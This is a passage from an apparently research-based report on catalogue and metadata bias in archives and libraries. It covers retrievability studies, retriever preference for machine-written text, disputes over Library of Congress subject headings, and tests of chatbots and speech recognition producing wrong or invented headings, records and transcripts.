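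The subject indexing increased the number of relevant items searchers found by an estimated 82 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 124 per cent). Independent experts rated samples of the results and found no sign that searchers had lowered their standards when they used the fuller database. But the benefit depended heavily on the searcher. One searcher's average rose from 9.5 relevant items per topic to 31.8, while another's rose only from 20.8 to 21.8. Some searchers can apparently make up for missing tags through persistence and a good choice of words. Most visitors to a broadcast archive are probably less persistent than a paid searcher and choose search words less well.

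Professional indexers assigned all of these tags, so the figures do not measure how much AI tags would add. They do show how much a tag can affect whether a search finds an item. If software tags company reports more completely than union reports, as in the earlier factory example, company reports will benefit more.

### Retrievability in a newspaper archive

For *Querylog-based Assessment of Retrievability Bias in a Large Newspaper Corpus* (2016), Traub, Samar and colleagues obtained the whole digitised newspaper archive of the National Library of the Netherlands, which held 102.7 million articles, advertisements, official notices and captions published between 1618 and 1995. The library also supplied logs of searches on its website, Delpher, from about five months in 2015. Software that reads the letters on scanned pages produced the searchable text, which therefore described the pages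 much as a machine transcript describes a broadcast.

The researchers ran 957,239 real queries through three standard ranking formulas, including BM25. They counted only the first ten results, since Delpher shows ten per page and few users look past the first page. Depending on the formula, 95 or 96 per cent of the items never appeared in a top ten. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly those appearances were spread across items, was 0.97 or 0.98.

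Much of this inequality results from the limited number of places in the search results. There were about 9.6 million places for 102.7 million items, so more than 90 per cent of items would have been left out under any ranking formula. BM25 filled the places with 4.7 million different items, about half the possible number. Traub and colleagues warn that items nobody could have retrieved dominate the Gini coefficient, which was only 0.40 to 0.46 among items that appeared at least once.

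The researchers also checked whether items with low retrievability scores are really harder to find. They divided the items into four groups by retrievability, drew 1,000 from each, and searched for each item using two or three of its most frequent words. For each search, they divided 1 by the item's rank in the results, so first place gave 1 and second place gave 0.5. These values averaged 0.17 for the least retrievable group and 0.38 for the most retrievable. So even people who know what they are looking for will have more trouble finding items in the least retrievable group.

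Short items tended to be less retrievable, and so did items with poor scans, judging by the text-recognition software's confidence scores. The result for scans is the study's closest parallel to AI transcripts, because it relates the quality of machine-read text to how easily an item can be found. It is only a correlation, and badly printed pages may also differ in what they contain, but the likely reason is that a misread word cannot match a query.

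Another result shows that the Gini coefficient can stay almost the same even when searches return many different items. In one run, the researchers reduced words to their stems and removed very common words, and in another they did neither. The coefficients were nearly identical, but about 41 per cent of the items that BM25 had placed in a top ten in the first run did not appear in any top ten in the second. An archive could therefore introduce AI tags and see no change in its Gini coefficient, even though many of the items its users see had been replaced. To detect this, it would have to compare the items themselves, group by group.

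Unequal retrievability can also reflect what people want. Users had viewed 40 per cent of the official notices but under 3 per cent of the articles. Names of people and places made up 56 of the 100 most frequent words in the real queries. The setup that found the most items users had viewed, 29 per cent, did not have the most equal scores, so an archive that aimed only for equal scores could make its search worse.

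*T-Retrievability* (2025) groups similar queries into topics and calculates inequality in retrievability within each topic. If people rarely search for strikes, all strike reports will score low. But if union reports score far below company reports within that topic, public interest in strikes cannot explain the gap.

The choice of queries also matters. Most earlier studies had to invent queries by sampling words from the documents, but more than half of the items that Traub and colleagues found in the top ten with real queries never appeared with invented ones. Jahani et al. (2024), in *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content*, used queries that people had typed into Google, because many readers reach a library's pages that way and never use its own search.

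### Search models and machine-written text

When an archive adds AI summaries to a catalogue that already contains staff-written ones, embedding search may rank the two differently even where they say the same thing, an effect researchers call source bias. They test for it by having a language model rewrite human-written passages without changing the meaning, then putting both versions into one collection and comparing their rankings. Early studies found that embedding models ranked the machine-written version higher. More recent work attributes much of this bias to the embedding models' training.

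Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared models before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries and passages that people marked as relevant to them. Before this training, Contriever, a model that had learned from unlabelled text, was tested on 300 scientific claims. It put the correct human-written passage first for 27.7 per cent of the claims and the machine-written version first for 22.7 per cent. After the training, the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 per cent. Models without such training showed no consistent pattern. One of them, E5, put machine-written passages first far more often on the scientific claims, but did the reverse on general questions.

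*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger test, of 13 models on 14 datasets. It compared the shares of human-written and machine-written passages in the top five results, giving higher places more weight. The five models trained mainly on passages marked as relevant gave machine-written text the larger share on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in most of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the difference varied widely. In a middling case, the weighted shares were 56 per cent machine-written and 44 per cent human-written. General-purpose embedding models, which archives may be more likely to buy, gave mixed results, and one of them ranked human-written text higher on nearly every dataset.

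Huang and colleagues looked for the cause of the bias in the training data. Passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model, a sign of fluent and regular prose, and used slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a model that learns these features as signs of relevance will also score machine-written text higher. However, the correlation between a passage's predictability and its score was very weak, at about −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the search models' own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance barely better than chance. Training on relevance labels is therefore a well-supported cause, but it remains unsettled which features of the text produce the effect. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing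 the training examples and, in finished models, by removing part of each embedding.

None of these experiments used catalogue entries, and a comparison in a real archive would be messier because AI summaries also differ from staff abstracts in content. But if staff described some decades of a collection and software described others, a search using a model like the five tested could return somewhat more from the machine-described decades, even if they held no more relevant material. Another model might favour the staff-described decades instead, and an archive would need to test its own model to find out.

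### Whether newer search makes tags obsolete

A missing tag may matter much less when a system can search every spoken word or the pictures themselves. The Associated Press built a search tool on this idea with the company Merlin One. In an interview on TVNewsCheck's *Talking TV*, Paul Caluori, the agency's vice-president of global products, said he had searched for Winston Churchill feeding birds in a garden. The tool returned about five videos and went straight to the right moment in each, though Caluori was sure that nobody had tagged them that way. This helps the agency because its photographs go back to the 1840s, long before anyone thought about metadata.

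Tags do lose some of their importance, as the drop from 35.9 to 27.0 per cent at Pittsburgh suggests, but transcripts and embeddings are machine descriptions too. The semantic search that Rattinger, Alliata and colleagues (2025) set up for the Swiss broadcaster RTS, described in *AI-driven Metadata Extraction and Semantic Search for Audiovisual Archives*, relies on AI to transcribe speech, recognise names, separate speakers and detect body poses. Errors at any stage can carry over into the search results. NARA is piloting both semantic search and written descriptions, rather than using search to replace descriptions.

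A system that computes embeddings directly from pictures avoids errors in the text, but it still searches a model's output for each item instead of the item itself, and people cannot read that output. A cataloguer who sees the tag "Lundby" on a report about Ljungby can correct it, but cannot look through the hundreds of numbers in an embedding and find the wrong one. Replacing the model also changes every item's position at once, and *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) reports that retrievability differs between embedding models even for the same queries. Gavali and colleagues add that one common family of image models, trained on modern web pictures, shows white and male subjects more often than their share of a collection warrants.

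*With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that an embedding model's blind spots, the people and things it tends to miss, can be predicted from the embeddings alone. An archive could therefore look for them before it opened a new search page, without the set of queries that the usual retrievability measurements need.

The Frankfurt photographs show why an archive might want several kinds of description. The plant in the sisal picture is indistinct, and the record's only other label is a shelfmark, so a searcher can identify the plant only from the expert's tag. Another photograph shows a building with a "Hotel Rümmler" sign. The photograph's tags are "hospitality trade" and "colonial style", and the hotel's name became searchable only when an AI model wrote a caption. Three further pictures show the same car in front of different buildings. Only one record gives the licence plate, but a comparison of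 image embeddings links all three.

Written text has similar gaps, since an author writing in the 1770s had no reason to use the terms that a modern researcher would type. Garrett's *Subject Headings in Full-Text Environments* extended Gross and Taylor's argument to a collection of eighteenth-century books, using material on the East India Company as its test topic. Northwestern University Library added subject headings to the records for these books even though readers could already search their full text.

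Caluori expects the best results from combining tags with AI search. His example was a dam that had broken at 3:02 the previous afternoon. A visual search engine can find pictures of a broken dam, but it can't identify which dam broke or when, so the agency's staff still need to record that.

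## What research on catalogue bias found before AI

An archivist can check that a dam broke at 3:02 on a certain afternoon. It is harder to say whether a report on the break is about engineering, flooding or a government's neglect of the valley below, and two careful archivists may well choose differently. Librarians have argued about such choices for more than half a century, mostly over the Library of Congress Subject Headings, the controlled vocabulary that most libraries in the United States and Canada use to describe their books.

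Headings don't alter books, just as machine tags don't alter recordings, so any harm that headings do counts against premise 2 of the low-risk argument. But premise 3 compares machines with human cataloguers, and the more biased the human work is, the easier it is for a machine to match.

### Why naming a subject is a judgement

A cataloguer has to decide what a work is mainly about, how narrowly to describe it, and which term on the approved list comes closest. A television report on pickets outside a yard that builds warships could accurately be listed under "Strikes", "Shipbuilding" or "Defence contracts", but a cataloguer with time for only one heading will help labour historians or military historians, not both. Adding headings helps up to a point, but a description that kept every detail would be as long as the work. Julia Bullard of the University of British Columbia, in *Typology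 of creator objections to subject cataloguing of their works*, compares indexing to a theatre spotlight, which makes a face recognisable at a distance but flattens its details.

Cataloguers also make a judgement when they choose words. In 1971 Eugene Frosio, the Library of Congress's principal subject cataloguer, rejected a proposal to replace "massacre" with "incident" in the Library's classification of American Indian history, replying that the Library named events "according to what they are actually called by authorities in the field". Marshall's *LC labeling* (1972) tested this rule on two events. The classification used "massacre" for Natchez in 1729, where Indians did the killing. It also used "massacre" for Wounded Knee, where the US cavalry did the killing, but the subject heading was "Wounded Knee Creek, Battle of, 1890". Frosio's rule left the Library to decide which authorities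 to follow, and Marshall suspected that it had consulted two sets of authorities.

### What the critics wanted changed

Sanford Berman, an American librarian, took up the subject while working in Zambia, where black colleagues told him that the Library's heading for black South Africans was a slur. In *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), he proposed changes to many of the headings he objected to. Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, counted 225 headings that Berman wanted changed. For "Chinese in the U.S.", Berman suggested "Chinese-Americans" and advised the Library to find out what groups call themselves. He wrote as though compilers could fix the Library's list by working through the corrections.

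Marshall welcomed Berman's book but doubted that changing headings one at a time would be enough. She traced the problem to a guide that David Haykin, head of the Library's subject cataloguing, had published in 1951. Haykin told cataloguers to use the term that most readers would look under and to serve minorities with cross-references. Marshall argued that a list shared by libraries everywhere has no identifiable reader, so its compilers had invented one who was white, Christian, male and heterosexual.

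Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star took the argument beyond libraries in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They examined the international list of diseases and causes of death, apartheid South Africa's racial categories, and a list of nursing tasks that researchers in Iowa drew up so that hospitals would record previously uncounted work. Once a task had a name, hospitals could credit nurses for it, but managers could also monitor it more closely. Bowker and Star concluded that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They thought this was unavoidable, and worried more that once a classification becomes part of daily routine, people stop noticing that anyone made a choice.

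In *The Power to Name* (2002), Hope Olson argued that people who name things shape how others perceive them. She compared eleven books with their Dewey numbers and Library of Congress headings, paying attention to groups such as Chicanas, lesbians and working-class women. She argued that cataloguing standards treated women as exceptions to a masculine norm, separated women's issues from the rest of knowledge, or left them out. In a review essay, Francis Miksa called the book a polemic but found its account of bias convincing. A sample of eleven books can show how these faults arise, but not how common they are.

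Olson's explanation makes Berman's remedy look insufficient. She traced the bias to the nineteenth-century ambition to describe all knowledge in one universal language, and replacing a bad heading with a better one still pursues that ambition. Emily Drabinski developed this point in *Queering the Catalog* (2013). She accepted that readers pick up stereotypes from headings, but she doubted that any vocabulary could be finally correct, because people keep revising the words and categories they use for themselves. She wanted librarians who work with the public to teach readers to question the catalogue as a biased text. Park and Tosaka, in *Marking Gender* (2026), describe this as treating vocabularies as "constructed, contested domains".

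### How headings go wrong

Olson and Schlegl's *Bias in subject access standards* gathered 93 works documenting bias by gender, race, religion, disability and other characteristics. Most of the strong criticism in this field concerns the list of subject terms rather than how cataloguers apply it to particular books. The faults also work in different ways, so fixing one may not fix another.

Marshall's simplest example was that the list had "Women as librarians" but no "Men as librarians". Giving only one group a heading treats the other as the default. In November 2023, Park and Tosaka measured this imbalance by extracting the headings for groups of people that contained "women", "female", "men" or "male". They found 2,142 feminine headings and 201 masculine ones. Of the feminine headings, 2,016 (94.1 per cent) had no masculine counterpart, including "Women accountants". Of the masculine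 headings, 75 had no feminine counterpart, including "Male high school teachers".

The record for a 2024 book on Sylvia Plath has the heading "Women poets, American", while the record for a 2024 book on James Buchanan Elmore has "Poets, American". Someone browsing "Poets, American" will find the Elmore book, but will find the Plath book only if the cataloguer also gave it that heading. Part of the imbalance starts with authors, since a writer on male accountants may never mention that they are men. But that can't explain the record for a 1984 study, which had the heading "Inuit women" and none for the men, even though the study's title named both Iñupiat men and women.

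The marked headings also help people find material. In Gross and Taylor's experiment, a search for "businesswomen" would have found almost nothing without them. Adding masculine headings would be fairer than deleting the marked ones for symmetry, which would make women harder to find, but it would take more of the cataloguers' time.

Offensive terms are easier to recognise. Marshall thought "Yellow peril", a racist phrase for a supposed threat from East Asia, was the most outrageous heading on the list. She also objected to "Mammies", which the Library introduced in 1967 for books on the oppression of enslaved black women, and asked how any librarian could send a young black woman to look under it. The Library had deleted "Yellow peril" by 2003, but "Indians of North America" remained in use for longer, and LLRX's *Classification as Colonization* still listed it among the problematic headings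 in 2025. Such terms insult people and also fail as search terms, because readers who use current language will not type them.

The list links headings with cross-references, and these links can do harm even when each term is acceptable by itself. In Marshall's day, the list placed both male homosexuals and lesbians under "Sexual deviations". Knowlton's tables record two other links that Berman wanted removed. One pointed readers from "Rogues and vagabonds" to "Gipsies", and the other from "Criminal justice, administration of" to "Lynching", which implied that lynching was part of the justice system. The Library removed both. In a system that widens searches through broader terms, like the one that returns sisal among the fibre-yielding plants, a bad link also adds items to results where they don't belong.

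Classification numbers have the same weakness. Gabriella Reyes points out in Catalogue & Index (2025), the periodical of British cataloguing librarians, that the Dewey system reserves the religion numbers up to 290 for Christianity and combines other religions with mythology. Before Dorothy Porter reformed the practice at Howard University, libraries shelved black writers under colonisation or slavery, whatever they had written about.

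When a catalogue lacks a term, its users have no wording to object to. Berman later ran cataloguing at Hennepin County Library in Minnesota, where he could add headings without waiting for the Library of Congress. He introduced "Afro-American philosophers" in March 1991. The Library of Congress followed in April 1998, according to the 1999 profile *Sandy Berman's Last Stand*. For those seven years, a library that kept to the national list had no exact heading for a book on black American philosophers. The Library of Congress added "Settler colonialism" in April 2021, long after historians had begun to write about it.

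These faults matter more because libraries share them. *Power and Change in the US Cataloging Community* (Knowlton, 2014) explains how this came about. An 1893 survey found at least seven sets of cataloguing rules in American libraries. In 1901 the Library of Congress began distributing its printed catalogue cards to other libraries, so they no longer had to describe the same books themselves. By 1914, 1,986 libraries in the United States and Canada were buying the cards, and by 1935 the number was 5,738, a large majority of the continent's libraries. From 1971 libraries could exchange records by computer through a network called OCLC. Many now contribute records and propose headings, but the Library of Congress still decides which headings enter the list.

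Because libraries copy each other's records, a heading that one cataloguer chose in Washington can appear in thousands of catalogues whose staff never considered it. A researcher who finds the same mistaken heading in ten libraries may think that ten cataloguers agreed on it. Archives that buy the same tagging model may likewise all repeat its mistakes.

### "Illegal aliens"

The best-known dispute over a subject heading began at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where a student came across "Illegal aliens" while researching a paper. In 2014 a student group that campaigned for undocumented immigrants worked with the college's librarians to ask the Library of Congress to replace the heading with "Undocumented immigrants". The Library refused because it preferred legal terms, and federal law used "alien".

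The students' cause gained support among librarians, and in January 2016 the American Library Association passed a resolution supporting the change. That March the Library announced that it would drop the heading "Illegal aliens" after all and use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" in its place. Republicans in the House of Representatives objected. In April, Diane Black of Tennessee introduced a bill to stop the change, and in June the House approved funding for the Library with an instruction to keep headings that matched the wording of immigration law. The Library asked the public for comments and then kept the heading for another five years.

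In November 2021 the Library replaced "Aliens" with "Noncitizens", and "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". Hyperallergic's *Just like Museums, Libraries Aren't Neutral* called the removal of the old headings "a small sign of movement". The Library did not adopt the term the students had asked for, and one of the replacements still contained the word "illegal".

Both sides in Congress thought the wording of a library heading was worth a vote, which suggests that catalogue terms have public effects and are not only a technical matter. Nobody involved measured whether the old heading changed anyone's opinion of immigrants, so the dispute is not evidence that it did. The usual procedure for revising headings could achieve little once Congress, which funds the Library, took an interest.

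### The Gulf of Mexico and Denali

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order renaming the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America and Denali, the Alaskan mountain, as Mount McKinley. By March, Catalogue & Index had reported that the Library of Congress had decided to fast-track changes to both headings. That decision came less than two months after the order, whereas the students' request had taken seven years.

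The Library takes the names of American places from the federal board that sets them, so it could say that it was only following its rules. The old names were political too. The mountain was officially Mount McKinley until 2015, when the Obama administration adopted Denali, a name that Alaska Native people had long used. Still, the rule lets whoever controls official names change catalogues far from Washington, including those of universities and countries that have no reason to follow a US president's order.

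The British editors wrote that the episode exposed "the fundamental fragility of our metadata supply chain". Britain has no organised channel for submitting proposals to the Library of Congress, and the list often lacks local terms that British readers would recognise. The editors planned a consultation on how to separate subject indexing from "foreign political agendas".

The effect on searching is probably smaller than the effect on what readers see. If the Library keeps the old name as a cross-reference and the search system uses it, someone who types "Gulf of Mexico" will still find the books. But the new name will appear on the records, including those for books that use the old name throughout.

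### What creators say about their own records

Bullard's team interviewed 50 authors, editors and artists about whether the catalogue described their own work accurately. One group had produced works on Indigenous topics that were published or reissued between 2015 and 2021, and the other had works in a volunteer-run library for a local LGBTQ community. Each interview lasted about half an hour and focused on the headings in the catalogue record.

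All 36 interviews about Indigenous topics contained at least one objection to the original record, as did seven of the 12 about the community library. The creators objected to what cataloguers had included and to what they had left out, often at the same time. One said that "just about anything is better than 'Indian'".

Some headings were wrong. A book about day schools on reserves had the heading "Residential schools", a different institution. Others were accurate but concealed the subject. A book on bitterly contested land claims had "Land tenure", and one on racial segregation in hospitals had "Hospital bed capacity". A cataloguer checking that last heading might well approve it, since the book does discuss beds, but a researcher looking for the history of segregation would have no reason to search for it.

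Several creators noticed that when books covered dealings between Indigenous peoples and the governments of Britain, Canada or the United States, the headings named only the Indigenous peoples and not the colonisers. Bullard describes one book that dealt mainly with Canadian laws and politicians, but whose record presented it as a book about Indigenous peoples. This is another case of the unmarked default, but here it hides who acted as well as who counts as normal.

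The study has limits, most of which Bullard states. She chose topics where earlier critics had already found fault, and for the Indigenous group she chose works with headings for which replacements had been recommended, so the figure of 36 out of 36 can't be generalised to whole catalogues. She had no comparison group, such as engineers or military historians, who may dislike their headings too. Headings also serve people other than creators, and some complaints, such as the absence of a term for a book's discipline, concerned things that subject headings are not meant to record.

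The way Bullard asked the question may also have affected the answers. Creators in the Indigenous group saw at least two versions of their record side by side, while those in the other group saw one. Bullard suspects this explains much of the difference between 36 out of 36 and seven out of 12. A single record looks finished and official, and people who know little about cataloguing hesitate to criticise it. A second version makes it obvious that somebody chose the words. If she is right, an archive that shows users only one set of tags has another reason not to treat a lack of complaints as a sign of quality. Bullard expects automated indexing to make these problems worse, because models would learn from past headings and the reasons for their choices would be harder to see.

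### The case for the headings

Defenders of the Library of Congress list rely on a principle that cataloguers call literary warrant, which holds that a heading should use the terms that published works use. On this view, biased headings reflect biased literature, and a cataloguer who cleans up the language misrepresents the books. Some reviewers made this objection to Berman in the 1970s. One of them, Seymour Lubetzky, also accused him of attaching "some sinister political significance" to a technical question. Another reviewer, Joseph Nitecki, thought the subject catalogue was only an auxiliary tool beside proper bibliographies. Their position is close to premise 5, that what happens in a catalogue has no effect outside it.

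Literary warrant is a good answer to critics who want headings to express their own values, but a weaker one to the creators in Bullard's study, who complained that the headings did not match the language of their works or fields. Assigning "Civil rights" to a book arguing that Indigenous sovereignty is distinct from civil rights violates literary warrant itself. Older headings can also violate it, because they preserve the usage of the books the Library held when it created them.

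A stronger argument for one shared vocabulary is that a historian who learns a heading in Boston can use it in Bristol, and a search across many catalogues brings together books that would otherwise be listed under dozens of local terms. Chan notes that the Library organised its catalogue partly to cooperate with as many American libraries as possible. Even Marshall called shared lists an economic necessity. If each library were left to rewrite the headings for its own readers, some would do it well, but most would not have the staff. Catalogue & Index's editors, who want headings that suit British readers, also complain that separate local projects duplicate one another's work.

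Many librarians resisted revising headings because staff had to find and alter the catalogue cards by hand. The Library's computerised catalogue made changes much easier from 1986, and universities such as Cardiff now use software rules to replace headings in bulk. These rules work when a single term replaces another, but not when a heading is split. When the Library divided "Negroes" into "Afro-Americans" and "Blacks" in 1975, somebody had to decide which new heading suited each book.

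The Library has nevertheless reformed more than its harshest critics suggest. By Knowlton's count, by July 2003 it had changed 39 per cent of the 225 headings Berman had criticised almost exactly as he had asked, changed another 24 per cent in part, and left 36 per cent alone. Some of the unchanged headings reflected honest disagreement about wording. Others kept an old default, such as treating white people as the norm. When Berman complained about "Jewish criminals", the Library added headings for Irish American, Italian American and several other groups of criminals, but none for white criminals.

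Bullard's interviews give some support to Drabinski's doubt about final corrections. Creators in the Indigenous group also reviewed a record that her team had taken or adapted from cataloguing projects designed to represent Indigenous people better. The old record had drawn objections in 36 interviews and the new one drew them in 18 of those, so the revision was worth making even though it did not resolve every objection. Several creators found that "Indigenous peoples", the replacement for "Indians of North America", had become so general that it no longer pointed to any place, and they asked for the names of particular nations, such as Muscogee.

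## Wrong, generic and invented labels from AI systems

Creators who wanted "Muscogee" on their records instead of "Indigenous peoples" were asking for a rare, exact term, but a language model is likely to supply the common, broad one. Holstrom's *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging* draws on earlier work suggesting that general-purpose models learned cataloguing from the millions of records the Library of Congress publishes. A model trained on those records will tend to repeat the cataloguing practices in them, including the ones that Marshall and Olson criticised.

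Training can also exaggerate a habit in the old records. Suppose that 90 of every 100 old records for books on a region's peoples have a broad heading and ten name a particular nation. If a system cannot tell from a new book's title which kind of heading it needs, the broad one is always its best guess, so it will give that heading to every new book. By the standard of the old records it is right 90 per cent of the time, but it drops the specific headings that cataloguers gave to one book in ten.

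A vague tag may still be better than none (premise 3 of the low-risk argument), and a record with a few errors may be too. Much depends on how often the labels are wrong and in what ways.

### Chatbots and the Library of Congress list

For *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, Dobreski and Hastings (2025) gave the same 98 exercises from a beginners' textbook to three free chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Copilot, in May 2024. Fifty questions asked for a Library of Congress subject heading and the other 48 for a classification number. The books had such descriptive titles that a student could answer from the title, author and publication details. If a chatbot offered several headings, its answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

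ChatGPT scored 54 per cent on the headings, Gemini 26 and Copilot 10. On Dewey numbers they scored 26, 17 and 9 per cent respectively. Of the 57 wrong Dewey answers, 27 were too general and only two were too specific. For example, one chatbot put a book on cathedrals at 720, the number for architecture as a whole, instead of 726.6. Similarly, ChatGPT's most common mistake with headings was to leave off the subdivision that makes a heading exact. It gave "Butterflies" for a book on the naming of butterflies. Gemini's headings were more often too narrow than too broad, so the tendency towards general terms is not equally strong in every model.

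Copilot gave the classification number for traffic engineering to books on railways, masonry and investment planning. It also classed a book on bush walking with hazardous materials, explaining that the terrain and the camping fuel could make the activity dangerous. A checker has to work out why that explanation is wrong as well as correct the number.

Holstrom asked ChatGPT and Copilot to catalogue 40 works: ten well-known books, ten obscure books, ten made-up titles and ten articles supplied in full. The Library of Congress's authorised list did not include 40.8 per cent of the Library headings Copilot suggested, or 25.9 per cent of ChatGPT's. Many of these looked convincing. For Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book on racism in search engines, Copilot suggested "Racism in technology", which the Library has never authorised. A reader might well type those words into a keyword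 search and find the book, but the heading would not group it with others on the subject, because no other library's records use it.

Copilot's share of unauthorised headings was 29 per cent for the well-known books, 49 per cent for the made-up titles and 51 per cent for the articles, while ChatGPT's stayed between 25 and 27 per cent. Holstrom concludes that Copilot was copying existing records where it could find them. Six of its ten headings for *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* matched the Library's exactly. A regional news bulletin from 1985 has no such record to copy, so a system's results on famous books are a poor guide to how it will perform in a broadcast archive.

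Library staff at Manchester Metropolitan University had a similar experience. *Augmenting cataloguers* (Korpet and Rees, 2025) reports that commercial chatbots could draft basic records, especially for popular titles, but also added details of the wrong book when staff had supplied the right ISBN. Korpet and Rees built a prototype that could consult their own cataloguing rules, and told it to use FAST, a simplified form of the Library of Congress headings. It filled in more fields than they usually had time for, but still formatted its headings in the older and far more common style.

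Companies have since replaced all the models in these tests, and current ones would very likely score higher. In a later project, *Enhanced archival metadata through AI*, Claude Sonnet 4 described 2,263 digitised photographs, and 64 per cent of the subject terms matched a FAST heading. Dobreski and Hastings documented their questions so others could repeat the test on later models. They expected the scores to date quickly but thought the types of error would remain useful to cataloguers for longer.

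### Restricting the model to real headings

Software can easily check whether a heading exists, so one remedy for invented headings is to allow only real ones. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025) used a small statistical model to predict how many headings a cataloguer would assign to a book, based on its title and abstract. They then had a language model produce that many headings. Finally, a program replaced any heading that was not on a list of about 318,500 real ones with the listed heading whose embedding was closest.

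The researchers used the small version of Llama 3.1, the model that Sweden's national library chose for long transcripts. They tested it on 2,100 books from the University of North Texas catalogue and treated the catalogue's existing headings as the right answers.

| Method | Headings per book | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 14.9 | 43% | 8% |
| Number of headings limited | 3.1 | 29% | 21% |
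| Number limited, unlisted headings replaced | 3.2 | 36% | 26% |
| Three rounds of prompting, unlisted headings replaced | 30.3 | 63% | 5% |

Replacing the unlisted headings improved both recall and precision, but no setting scored highest on both. The method with the highest recall produced 30 headings per book, almost none of which the cataloguers had used. Even at the highest precision, about three in four headings did not match the catalogue. Larger models did better without any of these aids. GPT-4, for instance, reached 59 per cent recall and 20 per cent precision, but Liu and colleagues could not afford to run their full method on it.

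Replacing an invented heading with a real one also makes the error harder to notice. A cataloguer who sees "Racism in technology" can look it up and find that it does not exist. If the program has already swapped it for the nearest real heading, perhaps one about technology in general, the cataloguer will find only valid terms in the record. An archive that uses this method would need to keep the model's original wording beside the replacement.

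### How often cataloguers agree

Liu and colleagues caution that a heading may be right even if a cataloguer chose a different one. *SHELF* (2026) cites the largest measurement of how often catalogues differ, from a benchmark called LCSHBench, which compared how different catalogues described 465,187 works. The records shared at least one heading at the level of the basic concept for 93.3 per cent of the works, but the sets of headings were identical for only 39.4 per cent.

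Cataloguers themselves fail to reproduce another cataloguer's whole record in six cases out of ten, which is a fair objection to the low precision figures in the hybrid experiment. But they usually agree on a main subject and differ over what to add, though part of that agreement may exist because libraries copy each other's records. The chatbots often made a different kind of mistake. In Dobreski and Hastings's test, half of the 101 wrong answers on subject headings were headings that do not exist, so those errors can't be explained as differences in judgement.

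Disagreement between people can help searchers. If one cataloguer prefers "Strikes" and a colleague prefers "Labour disputes", a researcher who tries either term will find some of the reports and can follow them to the other term. If a single model never uses one of those terms, a researcher who searches for it will find none of the reports the model labelled, and nothing to lead them to the other term. However, once staff discover a uniform error, they can often correct it everywhere at once, as Vanderbilt did when it filtered reporters' names out of its generated titles, whereas they cannot correct fifty years of abstractors' differing habits that way.

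### Records for a community archive

Many archives have no cataloguer. In *‘Appears to be about’*, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on material from one such archive, 140 digitised documents, photographs and other objects that volunteers had collected on the history of 4-H, a large American youth organisation. They asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o for records in Dublin Core, a standard set of 15 fields such as title, creator, date and subject. They kept their prompts informal because volunteers would probably do the same. One of five assessors compared each record with its source, and a second person reviewed 40 of the records.

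On average, 69.55 per cent of the fields were accurate, so a full record of 15 fields had four or five wrong. The scoring was lenient towards vague answers. For one set of minutes, for example, ChatGPT gave the creator as "4-H Subcommittee", although the document named a person.

Other mistakes would mislead a search. The file "Tape.pdf" was a scan of a videotape whose cover named a production company, "The Production Center at Arthur Young". ChatGPT described the file as a brochure by a man called Arthur Young. An entity-linking program could then have attached that name to a real person. ChatGPT also placed documents in plausible-sounding collections that did not exist.

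In one case, an AI system wrote a transcript with made-up headings, text and contact details, then based the record on it. Because the record matched the transcript, a checker who compared the two would have approved it, and would have found the mistake only by opening the original. Sweden's summaries are also based on transcripts.

ChatGPT was usually right when it marked a field as unknown, but it often filled in fields that it should have marked unknown. Records with no unknown fields were no more accurate than the rest, so volunteers could not treat completeness as a sign of quality. Wise and colleagues think better prompts and some background on the collection would have helped. They regard the records as useful rough drafts that need checking item by item.

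The University at Buffalo is using chatbots on a larger scale. Its archive of the public radio station WBFO holds more than 2,000 hours of recordings made between 1959 and 1999. Since 2024, Dunbar and Axford, the archivists in charge, have been giving transcripts to ChatGPT and Copilot, comparing the results of different prompts and choosing tools that poorer archives could afford. By their 2026 report they had described 1,230 programmes and saved a good deal of time. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the descriptions, and the 4-H results are not a reliable guide to it, because the Buffalo staff refined their prompts and worked from transcripts instead of scans.

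*UB Libraries’ WBFO archive celebrates the station that shaped NPR* (Anzalone, 2026) describes a collection that includes immigrants' accounts of arriving in Buffalo and a programme on the city's gay community. Listeners should be able to search and stream most of it in 2027. The article, which the university published, calls the collection catalogued and does not mention AI. It quotes Dunbar on a 1973 speech by the congresswoman Shirley Chisholm: "If you read a transcript of it, you wouldn't get it." A chatbot's summary of the transcript cannot recover her tone of voice either.

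Models do better when the recording contains the answer. In the GDELT Project's *Story Segmentation of TV News*, three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 divided five editions of the *CBS Evening News* into stories, and their divisions matched those Vanderbilt's staff had made by hand. Machine assistance also makes cataloguing more efficient, according to an intern writing in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *What Do We Owe?* (2026). The intern adds that it could help fill a large gap, since the vast majority of the archive's items have no structured list of the people who appeared in them or helped make them.

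### Transcripts of speech that nobody spoke

Speech recognition turned the spoken word Ljungby into Lundby, but it can also produce whole sentences when nobody is speaking. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) defines such hallucinations as fluent transcriptions with no basis in the audio.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains how invented text arises in Whisper, the OpenAI model from which Sweden's KB-Whisper descends. Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the sound and the text so far. The part of the model that makes these predictions also estimates whether the recording contains any speech. When the sound provides little evidence, a fluent sentence can still be the most probable continuation, and the model writes it instead of stopping.

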